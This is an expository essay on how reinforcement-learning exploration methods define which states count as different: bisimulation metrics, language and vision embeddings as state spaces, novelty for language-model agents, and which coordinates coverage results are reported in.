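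The designer also chooses c, which affects which states are neighbours. A hall is always 1 from the dock, but its distance from the storeroom is c/(1 − c), so it is much closer to the dock when c is 0.9 and closer to the storeroom when c is below 0.5. The distances also depend on the policy. If the robot went from the red hall to the storeroom instead, the two halls would be 9 apart, even though the robot could still reach the dock from both.

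### Without a reward, all states are the same

Now suppose the dock no longer gives a reward, so R is zero everywhere. Setting every distance to zero solves the equation, because both terms on the right are then zero. There is no other solution with finite distances. Let D be the largest distance between any two states. The Wasserstein distance is an average of distances between states, so it is at most D, and the equation gives

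D ≤ 0 + cD

Since c is below 1, this is possible only if D = 0.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, prove that no bisimulation distance can exceed the range of rewards divided by 1 − c. If every state has a reward of 5, the range is zero, so all distances are zero, just as they would be with no reward.

The dynamics cannot prevent this collapse. If two states differ, the states that lead to them can be told apart too, but there must be some difference to begin with. Without one, a robot stuck in a pit is treated as being in the same state as a robot that can go anywhere. Geometry-aware entropy and a nearest-neighbour reward of log(Rᵢ + 1) are then both zero for every policy, so the agent gains nothing by exploring.

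To make the metric useful without a reward, the designer has to replace |R(s) − R(t)| with another difference. *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation* (2022) allows any distance measure there, including those based on rewards or actions. If the designer sets the difference to 1 for states with different wall colours and 0 for states with the same colour, the two halls are 1 apart.

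The collapse can also occur when there is a task, because an agent that has not yet found a reward has received only zeros. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong studied Deep Bisimulation for Control, an algorithm from *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) that trains an encoder so that distances between embeddings match the metric. The algorithm made no progress in a task where a car must climb a hill before it gets any substantial reward. Adding a curiosity reward did not make it reliable, but it succeeded once the researchers also limited the length of the embeddings, which can otherwise grow without bound when the algorithm learns the dynamics at the same time.

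### Using actions to tell states apart

*Efficient Potential-based Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Inverse Dynamic Bisimulation Metric* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents LIBERTY, an exploration method that adds a third term to the equation, the difference between the actions that an inverse-dynamics network infers for s and t. The term was meant to stop the agent from collecting rewards for random changes, such as monsters wandering through a video game. But it also allows positive distances without a reward, because states now differ if the agent acts differently in them.

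Without a task reward, LIBERTY reached about 72% of 100 bins covering the state space of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. RIDE, which measures straight-line distance between embeddings, reached 69%, so the bisimulation metric made little difference to coverage here. On six simulated robots that received their task reward only every 10 or 40 steps, removing the inverse-dynamics term lowered the score in all twelve settings. With the 10-step delay, HalfCheetah's score fell from 2,973 to 1,783.

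A later paper, *BILE* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), argues that LIBERTY's representation still collapses when rewards are rare, but it assumes that the inverse-dynamics term is constant. This is reasonable for an agent that acts at random everywhere, because the expected difference between its actions is the same for every pair of states. The term varies once the agent has learned to act differently in different states, and LIBERTY's coverage of HalfCheetah suggests that its representation did not collapse there.

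LIBERTY did badly in harder environments. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested it on MiniGrid tasks in *Rethinking Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Effective Metric-Based Exploration Bonus*. It scored 0.12 in a chain of rooms and 0 in a corridor with a locked door, while their own method, EME, scored 0.67 and 0.91. EME compares the probabilities of all actions in the two states instead of single inferred actions. It also multiplies its reward by a measure of how much several reward predictors disagree, so the improvement may not come from the metric alone. When they applied EME to the output of an inverse-dynamics or bisimulation encoder, the exploration reward soon fell close to zero, because these encoders made most states look alike.

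*Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (Rudolph, Chuck et al., 2024) removes both the reward and the agent's policy from the metric. It replaces the reward difference with the distance between embeddings from an inverse-dynamics encoder, and averages the future term over random actions. The encoder alone captures an obstacle only when it is next to the agent, because only then does the obstacle change what an action does. The future term carries this difference back to states farther away, so the metric also reflects obstacles several steps ahead.

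They used the metric to pretrain encoders on random behaviour, not to reward exploration. In a maze with video clips in the background, agents with these encoders learned to reach a goal much faster than agents with encoders trained by reconstruction or contrastive learning. The metric had made the encoder discard the video and keep the agent's position and nearby obstacles.

For coverage, though, an encoder trained on inverse dynamics can discard too much information. Suppose a robot in an endless corridor can move one cell left, move one cell right or stay. If the cells are numbered in order, the remainders after dividing their numbers by 3 are enough to infer every move. An encoder that records only these remainders puts cells three apart at distance zero, so it distinguishes only three states in the whole corridor. A trained network may keep more than it needs, but the training penalizes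 unnecessary information. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that their encoder can miss controllable features that matter for a task.

### Using prediction errors and noise

BILE increases the distance between two states by the errors of a network that predicts the next state, so less predictable states are farther apart. The errors shrink as the agent learns its environment. If there is no reward, the distances shrink too, so BILE delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. By then the agent may have explored enough, and in simulated homes BILE revealed more of the map than LIBERTY or EME.

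*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TEB, a method that replaces the actual rewards in the metric with noisy predictions. A network outputs a mean and a standard deviation σ for each state and action, and TEB draws a random prediction from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Two independent draws from the same distribution differ by 2σ/√π on average, about 1.13σ. Liang and colleagues prove that the expected distances therefore stay above zero even where all rewards are zero.

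Positive distances can still be uninformative. If the mean is zero and σ is the same everywhere, the noise puts every pair of states, including a state paired with itself, at distance 1.13σ/(1 − c) instead of zero. The distances can be useful only where the network's predictions or uncertainty vary between states.

Liang and colleagues first tested TEB on six tasks in which a simulated robot arm learns from camera images and rarely gets a reward. TEB had the highest success rate on five. For example, it reached 98% on pushing an object back to a target, compared with 65% for an earlier bisimulation method. On three tasks, using predicted rewards in the metric mostly worked better than using actual rewards. Noise may not be the only reason, because the network predicts the sum of rewards over several steps, which can be positive before the agent reaches the reward.

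They then let agents explore seven mazes for 100,000 steps without reward, with ten runs per method. TEB covered the largest share of every maze. The table compares it with four other methods, including CeSD, which trains a set of skills to visit separate regions.

| Method | Square maze A | Corridor | Tree | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEB | 87% | 93% | 50% | 47% |
| CeSD | 71% | 82% | 40% | 46% |
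| Curiosity with inverse dynamics | 54% | 75% | 41% | 33% |
| State marginal matching | 42% | 84% | 25% | 34% |
| Proto-RL | 40% | 71% | 24% | 23% |

These results are good evidence that TEB explores mazes well, but weak evidence for the bisimulation metric. The agents received their two position coordinates directly, and TEB did not train an encoder. TEB's reward depended on how far the agent's predicted next position was from the average next position in a batch of experience. This was effectively distance on the map, and a true bisimulation metric would have reduced all such distances to zero in a maze without rewards.

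LIBERTY and TEB also share a design that makes them differ from a coverage objective. Both reward the agent for changes in a distance Φ, which LIBERTY measures from the starting state and TEB from the batch average:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When these rewards are added up over T steps, discounted by γ, all the intermediate terms cancel and leave

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If Φ is fixed, an agent that visits every room before step T gets the same total as one that waits near its destination and arrives at step T. This is deliberate, because it keeps the reward from changing which policy is best at the task. But any lasting incentive to cover many states must then come from changes in Φ during training.

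### Distractions and later tasks

Ignoring differences between states is useful when the task is known. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong give the example of a robot pouring coffee, which can ignore the colour of the walls and should treat two mugs with different patterns nearly alike. They also trained a simulated runner from camera images. Soft actor-critic, which does not use a bisimulation metric, did slightly better than their method against a plain background, but their method learned from less experience when natural video played behind the runner.

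However, the pattern on a mug matters if the next task is to fetch a particular mug. The second column below shows how much can change with the task in the four-state example. It keeps the dynamics the same but moves the reward of 1 from the dock to the red hall.

| Pair of states | Reward in the dock | Reward in the red hall |
|---|---|---|
| Red hall and blue hall | 0 | 1 |
| Red hall and dock | 1 | 1 |
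| Red hall and storeroom | 9 | 1 |
| Blue hall and dock | 1 | 0 |
| Blue hall and storeroom | 9 | 0 |
| Dock and storeroom | 10 | 0 |

An agent pretrained with the first set of distances can skip the red hall and still have full coverage, as long as it visits the blue one. If the later task is to reach the red hall, the worst-case penalty for a neglected state, −log d(s), is infinite. With the second set of distances, the agent gains nothing by distinguishing the dock from the storeroom. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that discarding information this way could lead to unsafe decisions in situations new to the agent.

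A designer could try to keep every future task open by setting the distance between two states to the largest that any reward between 0 and 1 would produce. The halls would then be at least 1 apart, because one such reward is given only in the red hall. The dial's thousand positions would also count as different states again, because a reward can be given at only one of them.

It is more useful to restrict the possible rewards to those that depend on something specific, such as the position of a block on a table. States that differ only in wall colours or dials that do not affect the block then belong to the same group, and differences in the arm's posture matter only to the extent that they affect where the block can go. An agent that covers these groups is well prepared for moving blocks but may never have practised a gesture that leaves the block where it is.

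## What changes when language or vision models supply the state space?

A designer who groups states by what they lead to has to specify which outcomes matter. Human language contains many such judgements, because people tend to have words for the differences they care about. The designer can take these judgements from a model trained on text or captioned photographs. The model describes each observation in words or turns it into an embedding, and the agent gets a reward for rare descriptions or for embeddings far from earlier ones. The reward formulas can stay the same, but the distances now depend on what people write about.

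### Frames that share a caption

In the earlier example of 100 rooms, one of them with a screen of random images, an agent that maximizes observation entropy spends most of its time in front of the screen. Tam, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations*, point out that a person would probably caption all such images "a TV with no signal". If captions define the states, a second frame of static with the same caption is not new, even if it differs from the first in every pixel. If every room has its own caption, caption entropy is highest for an agent that visits all rooms equally, so the agent gains by leaving the screen.

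Captions can also remove too much detail. If they name only five types of room, an agent reaches the maximum caption entropy, log 5 or about 1.6, by dividing its time equally between five rooms, one of each type, and gains nothing by visiting the other 95.

The details a caption omits can matter for control. The same push that slides a block across the middle of a table knocks a block at the edge onto the floor, but the caption "a block on a table" describes both starting positions. An agent that pushes the block to all 400 squares of the table therefore covers one state, the same as an agent that never touches it, while an agent that keeps knocking the block onto the floor covers two. More detailed captions would distinguish the edge from the middle, but choosing the level of detail is much like choosing a bin width.

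An agent can also work without captions if its image encoder was trained on them. CLIP, for example, was trained on captioned photographs to give each picture an embedding close to that of its caption. These embeddings vary continuously, so they can preserve some differences between pictures with the same caption. But the training does little to make the network preserve details that people leave out of captions.

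### Exploring a city by caption

Tam and colleagues let agents explore a simulated city of 270 by 270 metres without any task reward. The agents were instead rewarded for novelty within an episode, which Never Give Up computes from the distance between the current embedding and its nearest neighbours. The researchers divided the map into 1,024 squares, some of them inaccessible, and counted how many the agent reached with each embedding.

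| What the agent compared | Squares reached |
|---|---|
| Its map square, as a separate category | 539 |
| Its map coordinates | 346 |
| Captions, embedded by ALM | 241 |
| Captions, embedded by CLIP | 225 |
| Images, embedded by ALM | 162 |
| Images, embedded by CLIP | 153 |
| Images, embedded by an ImageNet network | 111 |
| Images, embedded by inverse dynamics | 83 |
| Nothing (random actions) | 60 |

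ALM, like CLIP, is a model trained on captioned images. Swapping one for the other changed coverage by 6 or 7%, a small difference compared with the gap between either model and ImageNet features. The choice between captions and images also made a large difference. The captions came from a program with access to the simulator, so the agents that used them had more accurate information than a camera provides.

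The first two rows show that the metric matters even when the agent knows exactly where it is. Treating each square as a separate category makes all squares equally different from each other, while using coordinates makes neighbouring squares similar. The category version matches the score, which counts squares, and it reaches over 50% more squares than the coordinate version.

An agent looking for new captions covered the map broadly, even though the captions did not identify places. They mostly described the object in front of the agent, and many scenes shared a caption. The agent presumably had to keep walking to find new captions because it had already seen what was nearby. Broad coverage was thus a side effect, and it might not occur in a city with identical streets.

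In a simulated house, agents learned to lift objects, put them in places and find a toy. Compared with inverse-dynamics features, embeddings from caption-trained models reduced the experience needed by 50 to 70% for lifting and placing, and by 18 to 38% for finding. ImageNet features helped with lifting and placing but hurt finding, where the agent sees many objects at once. They had also done poorly in RE3.

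### Does the meaning of the words matter?

Captions could help simply because they divide the environment into fewer states. To test this, Tam and colleagues trained a network to predict the correct caption for each image and rewarded the agent when the prediction was poor. In a control, they assigned captions to images by similarity in a random visual embedding, while keeping each caption about as common as before. Agents with the reassigned captions still learned to lift objects faster than agents with a purely visual novelty reward, but they failed at the putting and finding tasks. Both versions divided the images into a similar number of groups, so it also matters which images share a caption.

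*Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (Mu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the words themselves improve exploration. It used 13 tasks from MiniGrid and MiniHack, where the program issues messages such as "you kill the minotaur!". One method adds a reward for new messages to NovelD, which already rewards new states. The other trains a teacher to set the agent goals in words instead of map coordinates. Averaged over the tasks, the message reward raised performance by 85% and the verbal goals raised it by 47%.

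They then replaced each message with an arbitrary number. States that shared a message still shared a number, but nothing indicated that "go to the red door" resembles "go to the yellow door". For the message reward, this made no significant difference, but the teacher did 32% better with words than with numbers. So in these games, most of the benefit came from grouping states, and less came from similarities between the groups.

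The grouping depended partly on sensible decisions by Mu and colleagues about which differences between messages should count. They replaced every number in MiniHack's messages with the same symbol, so that messages about two flint stones and three flint stones would not count as different. They also removed the random names of pets and scrolls, and limited each environment to 100 distinct messages.

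When Mu and colleagues removed the reward for new states and kept only the reward for new messages, performance fell in both sets of tasks. An agent may have to cross several rooms before anything produces a message, and the reward for new states helps it reach that point.

### Asking a model what is worth doing

A new description can still be useless. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) give the example of an agent that keeps finding new ways to arrange the furniture in a house. At each step, their method, ELLM, gives a language model a description of the scene, and the model suggests goals for the agent, such as "chop tree". A second model compares the suggestions with a caption of what the agent just did, and the agent gets a reward if the two are similar enough. Each goal can earn a reward only once per episode.

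ELLM was tested in the survival game Crafter with many pointless actions added, such as drinking a furnace. Without a task reward, the ELLM agent unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode. Agents rewarded for novelty, or for entropy with a contrastive encoder, unlocked fewer than three, and an agent rewarded for every sensible goal unlocked nine.

Failing to suggest a useful goal can matter more than suggesting a wrong one. Codex, the model that Du and colleagues used, never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the agent needs to mine stone, so the agent got no reward for a skill that much of the game depends on. Current models are far more capable and would probably suggest the pickaxe, but the agent would still get no reward for any goal the model left out.

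The similarity measure also produced errors. When Du and colleagues replaced the game's exact captions with captions from a trained network, an agent that chopped a tree usually got credit for chopping grass too. An agent that chopped grass got no credit for it, because the captions described the result, collecting a sapling. ELLM still performed fairly well with these captions.

Changing the prompt affected the goals more than the results. The original prompt contained seven example goals, and six of the ten sensible goals for which the agent received rewards were among the actions in the prompt. Du and colleagues also tried a prompt with longer instructions and only two example goals. The share of suggestions that were sensible and possible fell from 65% to 34%, and among rewarded goals it fell from 67% to 44%. The number of achievements stayed about the same, so comparing achievements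 alone would not have revealed that the two prompts defined noticeably different objectives.

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) use a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. They argue that agents eventually exploit any hand-written formula for novelty, whereas people can recognize an interesting task without being able to define what makes it interesting. OMNI first favours tasks at which the agent's success rate is changing. The language model then receives a list of what the agent can already do and marks the remaining tasks as interesting or boring. OMNI makes the boring tasks a thousand times less likely to be chosen for practice.

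OMNI did better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone. But in Crafter, Zhang and colleagues had decided in advance which tasks were boring. They chose 15 interesting tasks, then added 90 boring ones that repeated them with different numbers, such as collecting three pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 extremely difficult ones. The experiment therefore tests whether a language model's judgement helps an agent learn what the researchers considered interesting, but not whether the researchers were right.

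*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the method to tasks that a model generates as code. Its archive of earlier tasks is too large for the model to read at once, so the program retrieves those most similar to the new task, and the model judges whether the new task is interesting compared with them. The judgement therefore still depends on the similarity measure used to select the earlier tasks.

### What counts as new for a language-model agent?

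When the agent is itself a language model, its observations are often already text. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats an observation as new if the same text has not yet appeared in the episode. It penalizes each repeated observation by a fortieth of the reward for completing the task. It gives no bonus for new observations, because a bonus could distract the agent from its task.

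They relate this penalty to entropy. In an episode with L observations, D of which repeat earlier ones, the entropy H of the observations satisfies

log L − ((D + 1)/L) log(D + 1) ≤ H ≤ log(L − D)

An episode with 51 observations, 20 of them repeats, thus has an entropy between 2.68 and 3.43, while one of the same length without repeats has an entropy of 3.93. Having fewer repeats raises both limits, although the entropy also depends on how the repeats are distributed.

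Dupty and colleagues trained a small language model for 100 steps, with and without the penalty, on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. In familiar scenes, the penalty reduced the share of repeated observations from 59% to 37% and raised the success rate from 39% to 58%. In unfamiliar scenes, the success rate rose from 34% to 52%. Each setting had only one training run, but the differences are large. After longer training, the agent succeeded at 94% of the tasks, compared with the 87% published for GiGPO, an earlier training method.

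The method suits ALFWorld's wording because every impossible action produces the same message ("Nothing happens."), so every failure after the first is penalized, whichever action the agent tried. In a program whose error messages included the time, every failure would count as new. Identical text can also hide progress. An agent that returns to a counter to fetch a second object may see the same description as before and be penalized even though the trip was necessary.

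For a model that solves mathematics problems, a state can be an entire solution. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) represents each solution by the average of the model's final hidden-layer vectors over its tokens. It measures novelty with the elliptical bonus that Henaff and colleagues used in MiniHack. In one experiment, a program generated many solutions and used the bonus to select a varied subset for checking. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this improved the average number of checks needed to find a correct solution by over 50% on four of the five problem sets.

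Averaging the vectors over the whole solution was more than twice as efficient as using only the last one. Strong models almost always benefited from selection, while the weakest gained nothing or did worse. Selection also failed to help when the sampling settings made the text more random. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent solutions looked novel without being correct, which would be a text version of the noisy-television problem.

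They also added the bonus to the reward during training. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the resulting model did as well with 80 attempts per problem as a model trained without the bonus did with 256. A checker still rewarded correct answers, which limited the incentive to produce nonsense. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses the same bonus for tasks whose answers a program cannot check, so the other rewards have to distinguish a new idea from an incoherent one.

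In *The Model Knows Another Way*, Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) count solution strategies instead of individual solutions, so two solutions that follow the same strategy count as the same kind of attempt even if their wording differs. They group a model's solutions by their hidden-layer vectors, then merge the groups into seven candidate strategies based on how the solutions are structured. They test whether examples or a short written instruction can make the model use each strategy, and keep the five that pass.

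The model usually relied on one strategy for a given problem. When its first attempts all failed, switching to the best alternative solved more problems than making further attempts with the same strategy. A training method based on this finding solved 26% of initially unsolved problems, compared with 17% for standard training. The result supports this way of grouping solutions, but it does not show that five is the correct number of strategies. The list excludes any strategy that the model cannot follow on request, even if it differs mathematically from the others.

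### Whose distinctions should exploration track?

The best argument for using human distinctions is that people will set most of the later tasks. Tam and colleagues add that language tends to group situations by cause and effect and leave out irrelevant detail. Du and colleagues cite experiments in which people explored video games much less effectively once the games no longer showed recognizable objects such as keys and ladders. If a household robot will receive requests in ordinary language, covering the situations people have words for is better preparation than covering camera images evenly. Assuming that people will set the tasks is also more realistic than assuming an opponent who can choose any state as the goal.

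However, people differ in what they distinguish. Du and colleagues also used a simulated home where a robot had to put objects in the places that a survey had determined to be correct. The language model's suggestions sometimes differed from the survey but were still reasonable, such as putting a vase on the living-room table. A model's answer can make one arrangement look like common sense when people would accept several.

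The proportions of the training data also affect exploration. By the change-of-variables rule, an agent that covers an embedding space evenly makes more visits to the kinds of states that the embedding spreads out. A model trained on many captioned pictures of dogs and few of pump valves could place two breeds farther apart than an open and a closed valve. An agent rewarded for covering that space would then gain little from trying the valve when inspecting a pump. None of these experiments measured how strongly such imbalances affect exploration, but Tam and colleagues expect their method to work less well in environments that look unlike the training photographs, such as Atari games.

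Some differences are also hard to put into words. Du and colleagues expect ELLM to be less useful for fine manipulation, where success may depend on a slight change in grip or force. A robot hand pressing gently on a block and one pressing hard enough to damage the table can have the same caption until the damage is visible. A scientist looking for an effect that nobody has described faces a similar problem, because a model trained on existing descriptions may treat its first signs as a minor variation.

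A model's distinctions don't have to come from human language, though. Tuyls and colleagues also applied their method to proteins, using embeddings from a model of protein sequences. The method needed 6.7 checks on average to find a plausible protein, compared with 240 for random selection. Another model judged plausibility. The embeddings distinguished proteins by patterns in their sequences, most of which have no everyday name.

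A designer can also reward both verbal and non-verbal novelty, as Mu and colleagues did with new messages and new states. Du and colleagues propose adding a novelty reward to ELLM so that an agent can discover skills the language model never suggests. The designer must then decide how much weight to give each reward. Mu and colleagues chose the weight by trying several values, and the best was 0.5 in MiniGrid but 50 in most of MiniHack.

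## Which coordinates are used to report coverage results?

Researchers choose a space in which to reward an agent for novelty, such as captions, embeddings or positions, and a space in which to score how well it explored. The two often differ. For example, Tam and colleagues rewarded agents for finding new captions in a simulated city, then counted the map squares the agents had reached.

The table shows both choices for METRA (the skill-learning method of Park and colleagues), C-TeC (the forward-looking method from *Temporal Representations for Exploration*), and RE3 (the random-encoder method of Seo and colleagues).

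| Method and robot | What the objective used | What the score used |
|---|---|---|
| METRA, Ant | 29 numbers for joints, speeds and position | Squares of floor, 1 by 1 |
| METRA, HalfCheetah | 18 numbers of the same kind | Stretches of track of length 1 |
| METRA, four-legged robot and humanoid | Camera images | Squares of floor, 1 by 1 |
| C-TeC, Ant | 29 numbers | Torso position in two dimensions |
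| C-TeC, humanoid | 268 numbers | Torso position in three dimensions |
| C-TeC, arm | 18 numbers, including the cube's position | Position of the cube |
| RE3, Hopper | Camera images | Entropy of the joint readings |

METRA's score for the Ant depends on two of the 29 state coordinates, and its score for HalfCheetah depends on one of 18. METRA and C-TeC also score the humanoid differently. A humanoid that kneels and gets up again on the same spot stays in one of METRA's squares, but it can pass through several of C-TeC's three-dimensional positions.

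The table lists C-TeC's runs with the full state. These test exploration better than its runs with a restricted objective, for which the designers had already chosen the coordinates that counted.

The choice of score can affect how researchers build the environment. For the robots that received only camera images, Park and colleagues coloured the floors with a gradient that gives each place its own shade. The colours are part of the environment, not METRA, so they don't give it an unfair advantage, but they do make the scored quantity visible in the images. The results therefore don't show how well METRA would explore an ordinary floor.

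### Walking or stretching

Park and colleagues argue that an agent seeking every kind of new state may keep finding new joint angles forever without exploring its surroundings. They write that such methods fail to cover the state space even for the Ant, and at one point specify that they mean its x-y coordinates. New joint angles are also new states, but a coverage measure based on x-y coordinates doesn't count them.

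A constructed example shows how far the scores can diverge. A four-legged robot has eight joints. Dividing each joint's range into three parts gives 6,561 possible postures. One agent walks all over the floor with a regular gait, while the other stays near its starting point and stretches its legs in every way it can.

| Constructed example | Walking agent | Stretching agent |
|---|---|---|
| Floor squares visited | 300 | 5 |
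| Postures visited | 60 | 4,000 |

The walking agent covers 60 times as many floor squares as the stretching agent, but the stretching agent covers 67 times as many postures. A reader who sees only the number of floor squares covered cannot tell whether a low-scoring method covers many postures, like the stretching agent, or explores badly in every respect.

Seo and colleagues scored pretrained Hoppers, simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, by the entropy of their joint readings, which they call the "ground-truth state space". The Hopper's standard readings in this suite leave out its horizontal position, so a Hopper that tries many postures on one spot can outscore one that hops a long way with a regular gait. The readings are "ground truth" in the sense that they come straight from the simulator, but they are not a complete or neutral description of the Hopper's state.

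### The x-y prior, cells and rooms

Some methods also use floor position to guide training. DIAYN, from *Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019), trains a network to predict from the agent's states which skill it is using, and rewards the agent when the prediction is right. As with other methods based on mutual information, slightly different poses are enough to earn the reward. In one experiment, the researchers therefore gave the network only the robot's position, which forced the skills to lead to different places. DADS, from *Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills* (Sharma and colleagues, 2020), rewards skills whose effects are predictable but different from one another. Its designers used the same restriction, which researchers call the x-y prior.

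Park and colleagues compared METRA with DIAYN and DADS without giving any of them the x-y prior, but scored all three by position. The comparison therefore tests whether each objective makes a robot travel without that prior. METRA did, even with camera images. This result is useful, but it doesn't establish that METRA covers more of the full state space.

Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019 for video games, keeps a list of the places an agent has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. Because exact game images rarely repeat, the program groups them into cells. The version without domain knowledge shrinks each image to 11 by 8 pixels in eight shades of grey and puts images that then look the same in one cell. The version with domain knowledge defines a cell by the character's position, the room, the level and the keys the character holds.

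In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 points with the shrunken images and over 650,000 with the hand-picked cells. The hand-picked cells separate situations that matter in this game, such as standing at a locked door with and without a key, while shrinking the image can easily make the key disappear.

Researchers have also reported results in Montezuma's Revenge as the number of rooms visited. The first level has 24 rooms, and in 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues reported that an agent with a novelty bonus had reached 15 of them. A room count is easy to understand and more informative than the game score when most agents score close to zero. But it doesn't increase when an agent finds a key in a room it has already visited, even though the key may give access to several other rooms.

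### Percentages of what?

Some papers report coverage as a percentage, which requires a total as well as a way of counting. *StateCraft* (Venturoli, Savov and colleagues, 2026) reports two very different percentages for the same data-collection program. The program clicked on folders, menus and other screen elements to gather examples for training a model to simulate a computer's file manager. Its designers wanted it to reach many different states, although it did not maximize entropy. They counted each folder view or type of dialog box as one state.

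By one measure the program covered 88% of the states, and by another it covered 9.6% of the folders. The 88% uses an estimate of how many states the program had missed. If it has seen many states only once, there are probably many more that it hasn't seen at all. The Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, turns this idea into a formula:

Ŝ = S + f₁² / (2f₂)

The program reached 5,615 states (S), 890 of them exactly once (f₁) and 530 exactly twice (f₂). The estimated total is S + f₁²/(2f₂) = 5,615 + 890²/1,060, or about 6,362 states, so the program reached about 88% of the estimated total.

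The 9.6% is a share of the folders that actually existed. Venturoli and colleagues ran 60 sessions, each with its own randomly generated set of folders and 20 runs of 300 actions. On average, the program opened 63% of the folders at the top level but only about 1% of those seven levels down. It almost never got near most of the deep folders, so they barely affected the counts of states seen once or twice. The estimate therefore mainly reflects states that the same way of clicking would be likely to find.

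The two figures also count different things and use different amounts of data, with the 88% pooling nearly 2,000 runs. Venturoli and colleagues warn that the estimate does not establish coverage of all reachable states, and that the formula assumes independent visits, while successive visits within a run are not independent. Someone who read only that the program had covered 88% of the states could easily conclude that it had opened most of the folders.

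The count of 5,615 also doesn't reflect how unevenly the program visited the states. The entropy of its visits was 6.7 bits, the same as if it had visited about 104 states equally often.

### Reasons to pick coordinates by hand

The main argument for scoring a robot by its position is that people usually want robots to go somewhere or move something. Of the five tasks on which Park and colleagues tested METRA's learned skills, four required the robot to reach given positions and one required it to jump over hurdles. The arm in C-TeC's experiments had to move a cube from one bin to another, so the cube's position is a sensible measure of progress. Trying many postures without touching the cube would prepare the arm poorly for this task.

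Reducing the state to two or three coordinates is also practical, because it makes bin counts informative and lets readers check the result on a map. If we divided each of the Ant's 29 numbers into ten ranges, there would be 10²⁹ bins. Almost every step of a moving robot would land in a new bin, so the count would mostly measure how many steps the robot had taken.

Hand-picked coordinates also prevent a method from inflating its coverage score by spreading its learned encoder's embeddings apart, because doing so doesn't change the number of floor squares the robot has visited.

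These arguments justify using a score for a particular purpose, but not as a general measure of exploration. When researchers define both the coverage score and the later tasks by position, good results on both are weaker evidence than they seem, because the tasks largely test the same ability as the score. The hurdle task is more informative because it requires a movement that a count of track positions doesn't directly reward. METRA's backflips and static postures may also be useful for other tasks, but they add little or nothing to its coverage score.

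### What a coverage report should state

A report should name the coordinates in the claim itself. Readers can interpret "the robot covered more of the floor", but "the robot covered more of the state space" suggests that posture and speed counted as well. The report should also state whether the researchers restricted the objective to the scored coordinates or changed the sensors to reveal them, as with the coloured floors.

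A report should also give the bin size, because changing it can reverse a ranking, as changing the scale did for the agents in the room and the corridor. Making floor squares ten times narrower multiplies the count of visited squares by about ten for a robot that runs along straight lines, but by a hundred for one that searches every part of an area.

Raw counts mean little without this information, because they depend on how finely the researchers divided each space and how much of it the robot could reach. After 500 million steps, C-TeC had covered about 2,500 positions with the Ant, 230 with the humanoid and 135,000 with the cube. These counts do not mean that the arm explored nearly 600 times as well as the humanoid. A report should also give the number of reachable bins, if known.

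Another choice is the period over which visits count. Park and colleagues used three:

| Coverage | Visits that count |
|---|---|
| Policy | 48 runs of the current policy, each with a randomly drawn skill |
| Queue | The latest 100,000 training runs |
| Total | All training runs so far |

The METRA paper compares METRA with other skill-learning methods by policy coverage. For most comparisons with exploration methods it uses total coverage, which it describes as more generous to those methods because an exploring agent may visit different places at different times. Total coverage is the right measure when the goal is to collect varied data, but policy coverage is better when the agent should still be able to reach the places it has found.

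Total coverage can also stop distinguishing between methods. In METRA's simulated kitchen, the score was the number of tasks completed out of six chosen in advance, and most methods reached the maximum at some point during training. Park and colleagues therefore reported policy and queue coverage instead.

Finally, a report should give results in a second coordinate space. If the researchers have saved the full states, they can score the same runs again without training anything. For the Ant, they could report the entropy of its joint angles alongside the count of floor squares. The conclusion depends less on the choice of coordinates if one method leads in both spaces, while a reversed ranking shows that the methods explore different things.

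*Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* shows how informative a second measurement can be. It trains agents on the best of several sampled actions, which is meant to keep their actions varied. Raising the number of sampled actions from one to four made the actions more varied for both Ant and HalfCheetah. As a second measurement, the paper estimates the entropy of the observations that each trained policy visited, using a shared scale.

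| Entropy of visited observations | One sample | Four samples |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 24.4 | 21.6 |
| HalfCheetah | −11.3 | 8.4 |

With HalfCheetah, more varied actions came with more varied observations, but with the Ant they came with less varied observations. Values in different rows are not comparable, because the robots have different sensors. The paper therefore treats the variety of actions as only a proxy for exploring states, and leaves open whether its method improves state coverage. Counting the floor squares each robot visited would have been a useful third measurement, since the simulator, Brax, leaves floor position out of these robots' observations by default.

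## Can options be counted without deciding which ones differ?

Economists and philosophers faced a similar problem when they tried to compare how much freedom people have. They describe a person's situation as an option set, a list of the things the person could choose, and ask which of two sets offers more freedom. The simplest method is to count the options, but the count depends on which options are listed separately.

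### Three axioms and a count

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that the only way to rank sets of options by freedom of choice that satisfies three plausible axioms is to count the options in each set. Under indifference, all sets with a single option rank equally, because someone with one option has no choice. Under strict monotonicity, two options offer more freedom than either of them alone. Under independence, adding the same new option to two sets, or removing it from both, doesn't change how they rank.

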